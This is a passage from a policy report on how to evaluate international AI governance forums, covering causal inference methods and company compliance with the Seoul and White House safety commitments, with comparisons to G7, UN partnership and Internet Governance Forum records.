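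The strength of a clue depends on how likely it would be under each explanation. Suppose an assessor thinks it equally likely that the forum did or didn't lead to the law. A paper with the forum's wording would turn up 40 percent of the time if the forum had led to the law, and 5 percent of the time if it hadn't. Once the assessor finds the paper:

- Chance that the forum led to the law: (0.5 × 0.4) ÷ (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.05) ≈ 89 percent

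These probabilities are guesses, but writing them down lets somebody else disagree with a particular one.

Tracing a decision takes weeks, and cabinets may keep the best documents secret. In interviews, people who attended the forum tend to exaggerate its influence, while a minister may prefer to take the credit. Assessors are also drawn to successes. For every law they trace, they should find out where the proposal stopped in a participating country that passed no such law.

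#### Comparing countries that took part with those that didn't

The third method seems closest to a scientific experiment. An assessor might compare 20 countries that took part in a forum with 20 similar ones that didn't, counting how many in each group have a team that responds to AI incidents.

| | Before the forum | Two years later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 participants | 9 | 12 | +3 |
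| 20 non-participants | 2 | 4 | +2 |

Participants were ahead by seven teams before the forum and by eight teams, or 40 percentage points, two years later. The forum's possible effect is therefore one team, or 5 points. Without the baseline, the whole lead could be attributed to the forum.

Even that one team may not be a result of the forum, because countries choose whether to attend. A government that sends officials to a meeting on AI safety probably has a minister who worries about it, and that minister might have set up a team anyway. This self-selection makes it unreliable to compare countries that attended with those that didn't. Matching countries by income, population and existing laws helps only a little, because the important difference is the minister's interest, which no database records.

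The same problem has misled researchers on treaties. Beth Simmons found in 2000 that countries that had accepted an International Monetary Fund rule against restricting certain foreign payments broke it less often than others. In *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005), Jana von Stein re-examined the evidence and concluded that the legal commitment had little effect of its own, and that most of the difference arose because the countries that signed were already more likely to comply.

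A lottery would solve much of this. If 40 countries apply for 20 travel grants, the donor can draw lots, so that countries with interested ministers are equally likely to end up in either group. Countries that lose the draw might still pay their own way or read the results online, which would make the forum look less effective than it was. Twenty countries per group is also a small sample. If about half of all countries set up a team, chance alone could separate the groups by 1.96 × √(2 × 0.25 ÷ 20) ≈ 31 percentage points, so only a very large effect would be detectable.

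Comparing countries that attended with those that didn't is even harder for a universal forum. The first Global Dialogue had 163 delegations, which leaves only about 30 UN members for comparison, and countries that stay away from a meeting nearly everyone attends are unlikely to be typical.

### Did companies keep the Seoul commitments?

In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit. According to the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks by the next summit, in Paris. The framework had to define the thresholds above which a risk would be intolerable. "In the extreme", companies would not develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds.

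This promise was unusually easy to check because it specified the companies, what they had to produce and the deadline. Nobody was assigned to check it, so outsiders did, and their results vary with when they checked and which companies they counted.

| Question | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| How many had fully complied soon after the deadline in February 2025? | 6 of 16 (38 percent), with 4 more partly compliant | ITU |
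| How many had published a framework by December 2025? | 12 of 20 (60 percent) | METR |
| How many did so without having had one before Seoul? | 9 of 17 (53 percent) | METR |

The first row comes from a civil society tracker cited in ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). The total rises to 20 in the second row because four companies joined later. The British government's page for the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) shows new names added on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened. Counting those companies as late would be harsh, but leaving them out afterwards would also change the score.

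The count of 12 comes from METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). An earlier edition (2024) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had released detailed policies before they signed. The third row excludes these three companies. However, Google DeepMind published its policy only four days before signing, so the approaching summit may have led it to publish sooner.

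METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six of the remaining eight companies as having no framework, including Mistral and Zhipu. The other two were IBM, which had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung, which had published a framework for AI on its devices. Mistral and Zhipu (now called Z.ai) still had no framework two years after signing, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which used evidence up to 3 June 2026.

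#### What the frameworks contain

A published framework can still be weak. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 percent, with Anthropic highest at 34 percent and Cohere lowest at 8 percent.

The scores are low partly because they use a demanding standard that draws on aviation, which has had decades to develop its methods. But a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, so much of the shortfall was avoidable. The frameworks often say that a company "may consider" an important step, which makes it hard to tell afterwards whether the company broke a commitment. The scores cover only what companies wrote, and companies may do more or less than that.

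The promise to stop is the most important part for anyone worried about loss of control. In METR's December 2025 comparison, nine policies had conditions for halting deployment and eight had conditions for halting development. Only six signatories (30 percent) had policies with both: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Emirati company G42.

By June 2026, four of those six had weakened or dropped their pledges to pause unilaterally, according to the Future of Life Institute. Some made a pause depend on what competitors do. The institute is a campaign group, although a panel of seven outside experts awards the index's grades. The institute didn't assess Microsoft or G42.

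It is debatable whether these four companies broke the Seoul commitments. The text lets a company's approach "evolve" if it publishes its reasons, so a company could argue that it followed the rules for changing its policy. A critic could reply that the promise not to build an uncontrollable model had no exception for what competitors do. The signatories could have avoided this dispute by stating which parts no company could change on its own.

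#### How much was due to Seoul?

METR proposed this kind of policy in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September, before the Bletchley summit. The idea therefore predates the Seoul summit, but the deadline set there plausibly got up to nine more companies to put something in writing, some of them in the last weeks before the Paris summit.

Some governments have since made such policies compulsory. Stelling and colleagues explain that California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million for each violation. A framework published now is therefore weak evidence of Seoul's influence. The voluntary frameworks may have made the law easier to pass, since legislators could point to companies that already had one. That might be the summit's largest effect, and an assessor could test it by tracing the bill's early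 drafts.

### What other voluntary pledges suggest

#### The White House commitments

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on matters such as testing models and protecting them from theft. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned these into 30 yes-or-no indicators and checked them against what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two of them independently scored every indicator, and the whole team settled disagreements.

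On average, companies met 53 percent of the indicators. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent. The two scorers initially agreed on 363 of 480 judgements (76 percent). Correcting for chance gives a kappa of only about 0.5, assuming both scorers awarded points at about the same rate as in the final scores. The researchers attributed much of the disagreement to the vague wording of the commitments.

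Companies did worst on protecting their model weights, the files someone would need to steal to run a copy of the model. Eleven of the 16 scored zero. The study's abstract gives the average as 17 percent and its results section gives 22.9 percent, but the second figure can't be right. No company got more than two of the three points, so even if the other five all got two, the average would be about 21 percent (5 × 66.7 ÷ 16).

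A zero here means the researchers found no public evidence, and a company might reasonably keep its security arrangements secret. High scores can mislead too. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-made pictures and sound, but many of them made no models that produce either.

The study's results also illustrate self-selection. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, averaged 74 percent, against 41 percent for the other companies. The members are six of the largest developers, which already had more safety staff and more to publish, so the gap doesn't show that joining the forum makes companies keep their word. The study also has no scores from before the companies signed, so it can't show whether the commitments changed anything. Partly to answer that question, Wang and colleagues suggest that companies should report what they did for each promise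 six months after making it.

These findings apply well to other AI forums, because the promises and the companies are similar. A forum should expect large differences between companies, and it should write a requirement for evidence into the commitment. For model security, that could mean letting a trusted inspector check a company's security and publish only whether it passed or failed.

#### The G7's compliance scores

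The G7 Research Group, a network of students, scholars and professionals based at the University of Toronto, has scored members' compliance with the G7's promises every year since 1996. For each promise, a member gets +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance and −1 for none. The group converts the average score to a percentage, so partial compliance counts as 50 percent.

The latest results appear in van Nieuwstadt and Goheen (2026), *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report*. The average for 20 promises from the 2025 summit in Canada was +0.61, or 80 percent. The report's table has 160 scores, one for each of eight members on each promise:

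- Full compliance: 106 (66 percent)
- Partial compliance: 45 (28 percent)
- No compliance: 9 (6 percent)

"80 percent compliance" therefore means members fully kept two-thirds of the promises. The group also chose the 20 promises from 148, so the score is weak evidence of compliance with the other 128.

Members scored highest on promises that required the least action. They scored 100 percent on a promise to "promote" investment in quantum technology, which almost any government does in a normal year. They scored lowest, 31 percent, on a promise to develop a roadmap with minimum standards for critical minerals markets, and outsiders could check whether that roadmap existed.

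Dobson, a research associate in the group itself, criticises easy promises in *G7 France*, writing that high compliance on development aid consistently came from "low-cost actions directly within leaders' control". The scoring rules also make it hard to see what a summit added. The Global Governance Program's *Compliance Coding Manual for International Institutional Commitments* (2020) counts promises to continue existing behaviour, on the assumption that the behaviour would otherwise lapse or dwindle. That is sometimes true, but an assessor would need to investigate what would have happened without the promise.

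Stricter scoring may give lower results. In *Economic Summit Declarations, 1975–1989* (1992), George von Furstenberg and Joseph Daniels scored 209 earlier summit promises mainly by whether the promised economic result occurred. The average score was +0.31, or about 66 percent using the Toronto group's conversion. The two sets of scores cover different promises and decades, so the method can explain only part of the gap.

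The G7 Research Group (2026) reports 91 percent compliance with the G7's 2025 promises on AI, quantum and digital technology. These include helping small firms adopt AI and using it in energy systems, but none concerns controlling frontier models. The 91 percent is not a reliable forecast for safety promises, which may reduce a company's sales or cause a quarrel between allied governments. The warning about vague wording applies to them much better, because a forum can get a high score by promising only to "promote" things.

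#### UN sustainability partnerships

At a 2002 summit in Johannesburg, the UN encouraged governments, companies and campaign groups to form partnerships for sustainable development, and hundreds registered. In *Transnational Multistakeholder Partnerships for Sustainable Development* (2016), Philipp Pattberg and Oscar Widerberg drew on research into more than 300 of them. Nearly two-fifths were inactive or had no measurable output. Roughly another quarter did work that had little to do with their stated goals.

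Pattberg and Widerberg list conditions that make success more likely, including clear goals, secure funding, professional management and regular monitoring. The list is sensible advice, but it comes from comparing partnerships that differed in many other ways, so it doesn't prove that these conditions cause success. For instance, a partnership that is already likely to succeed may find it easier to attract funding.

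The exact shares won't apply to AI, because registering a partnership took little effort and the subjects ranged from water to energy. The pattern should still worry anyone who launches an AI initiative at a summit. A year after the Bridgetown summit, an assessor could start by checking which of the proposed initiatives have a bank account and an employee.

#### The Internet Governance Forum's indicators

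The Internet Governance Forum (IGF), which does not conduct negotiations, has had twenty years to produce results. The IGF Secretariat's *IGF 2025 Progress Report* (2026) organises its account around four aims: hosting policy dialogue, bringing organisations into closer collaboration, exchanging information, and strengthening capacity in developing countries.

These are reasonable aims, and the second and fourth are outcomes. But the report leads mostly with evidence of activities, such as more than 9,000 participants, over 260 sessions and more than 100 open online meetings. The section on collaboration begins with participation in the annual meeting, and the section on capacity begins with participation from developing countries. Both measures can improve when more delegates come to Norway, even if those delegates learn nothing.

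People close to the forum know that this is a weakness. *Beyond permanence* (Cassa and Esterhuysen, 2026) describes a webinar where David Souter, an expert on technology and development, asked how much the forum influences thinking in major governments, the World Bank or technology companies' boardrooms. Another speaker said that the forum's working groups produce results that few people know about and that rarely influence policy. The UN's decision to make the forum permanent shows that governments value it, but this may be because it is an inexpensive place to talk.

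Jordan Carter, one of the speakers, suggested that the 2026 meeting hold a session on the trade-offs of a single issue, such as age limits for social media, with an explicit link to a policy process elsewhere. This would make the forum easier to assess, because an assessor could look for the session's arguments in a ministry's papers a year later. The Global Dialogue also needs to be easier to assess. Its organisers can already report impressive attendance, and they will be tempted to report only that.

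### A provisional scorecard for two forums

Bletchley took place three years ago and the first Global Dialogue five months ago, so they cannot fairly be judged by the same standard. The table shows the position in early December 2026.

| Question | Safety institutes after Bletchley | First Global Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| What did it produce? | Known: Britain launched an institute, and a network now has ten members | Known: a co-chairs' summary without commitments |
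| Do participants understand one another better? | Known in part: members agreed on eight points about testing | Contested: the co-chairs saw convergence, but on very general points |
| Do participants act differently? | Known: institutes test models together, and some developers give them access | Too early to tell |
| Do countries that build no frontier AI benefit? | Contested: Kenya takes part, but no Latin American or Caribbean country belongs | Too early to tell: many delegations were new to AI talks |
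| Is the risk lower? | Too early to tell: testers have found flaws, but nobody has measured the harm avoided | Too early to tell |
| Would it have happened anyway? | Contested | Too early to tell |

The institutes have the better record. For example, OpenAI reported in September 2025 that the American institute had found two security flaws in its ChatGPT agent, which the company fixed within one business day. The fix is an outcome, but it could count as impact only if an attacker would otherwise have found the flaws first, which nobody can know.

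Bletchley's share of the credit is harder to judge. Britain had a government taskforce on frontier AI months before the summit, and turned it into the institute. The United States announced its own institute on the summit's first day, two days after a presidential order on AI. Both governments might have done much the same without a summit, though it gave them a deadline for an announcement. The later institutes in Kenya, Japan and South Korea are a better test. An assessor could find the first budget paper proposing an institute in each country and check whether it mentions Bletchley, Seoul or neither.

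It would be useful now to record a baseline for the Global Dialogue, before the New York session in May 2027. An assessor could pick 40 countries at random from the delegations new to AI talks and ask each whether a named official handles AI incidents and which law lets that official demand logs. Asking the same questions in May 2028 would show what had changed. It wouldn't show why without a comparison group, so the assessor would also need to trace a few of the changes to their causes. A finding that almost nothing had changed would be informative even without a comparison group.

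### Can an assessor measure trust?

Diplomats often object that this kind of assessment misses a forum's real value, which is trust between people who will one day have to deal with a crisis. They argue that no indicator can capture that trust. A regulator who has had dinner with a company's lawyer may get the company's logs with one phone call, rather than waiting a week for a reply as a stranger would.

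The objection is partly right. An assessor who counts only pledges will miss that telephone call. Trust may prove useful only once in ten years, so a forum can look useless for most of that time. Measurement can also do damage. If a funder rewards officials for each call to a foreign colleague, they will make unnecessary calls, and a lawyer who expects every conversation to appear in a report will say less.

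But trust that matters changes what people do, and some of that is visible. The fifteen states could check:

- Whether a regulator can name the person to call at each company, and whether that person answers.
- How long a company takes to answer a request from a regulator who attended, compared with one from a regulator in the same region who didn't.
- Whether banks and companies tell the group about near misses that no rule requires them to report.
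- Whether the contact survives when one of the two people changes jobs.

The second check also needs a baseline, because regulators who were already better connected may have been more likely to attend. The last check is probably the most revealing. If the forum has produced only a friendship between two people, the bank loses its protection when one of them retires.

Drills can test a relationship that people rarely need. After the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct line between Washington and Moscow. Operators on both sides sent test messages every hour, even though years could pass without a crisis that needed the line. The tests showed that a message would arrive, though they couldn't prove that the two leaders would believe each other. Most AI forums can't show that a message to the people on their contact lists would arrive.

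Funders can also compare the cost of different ways to build trust. If a $2 million summit and a $50,000 series of monthly calls leave regulators equally quick to help one another, the calls are better value. The summit's defenders may answer that people have to meet in person before the calls can work. They could test this by having a randomly chosen half of the contact people meet before the calls start, then comparing how quickly the two halves respond in the next drill.
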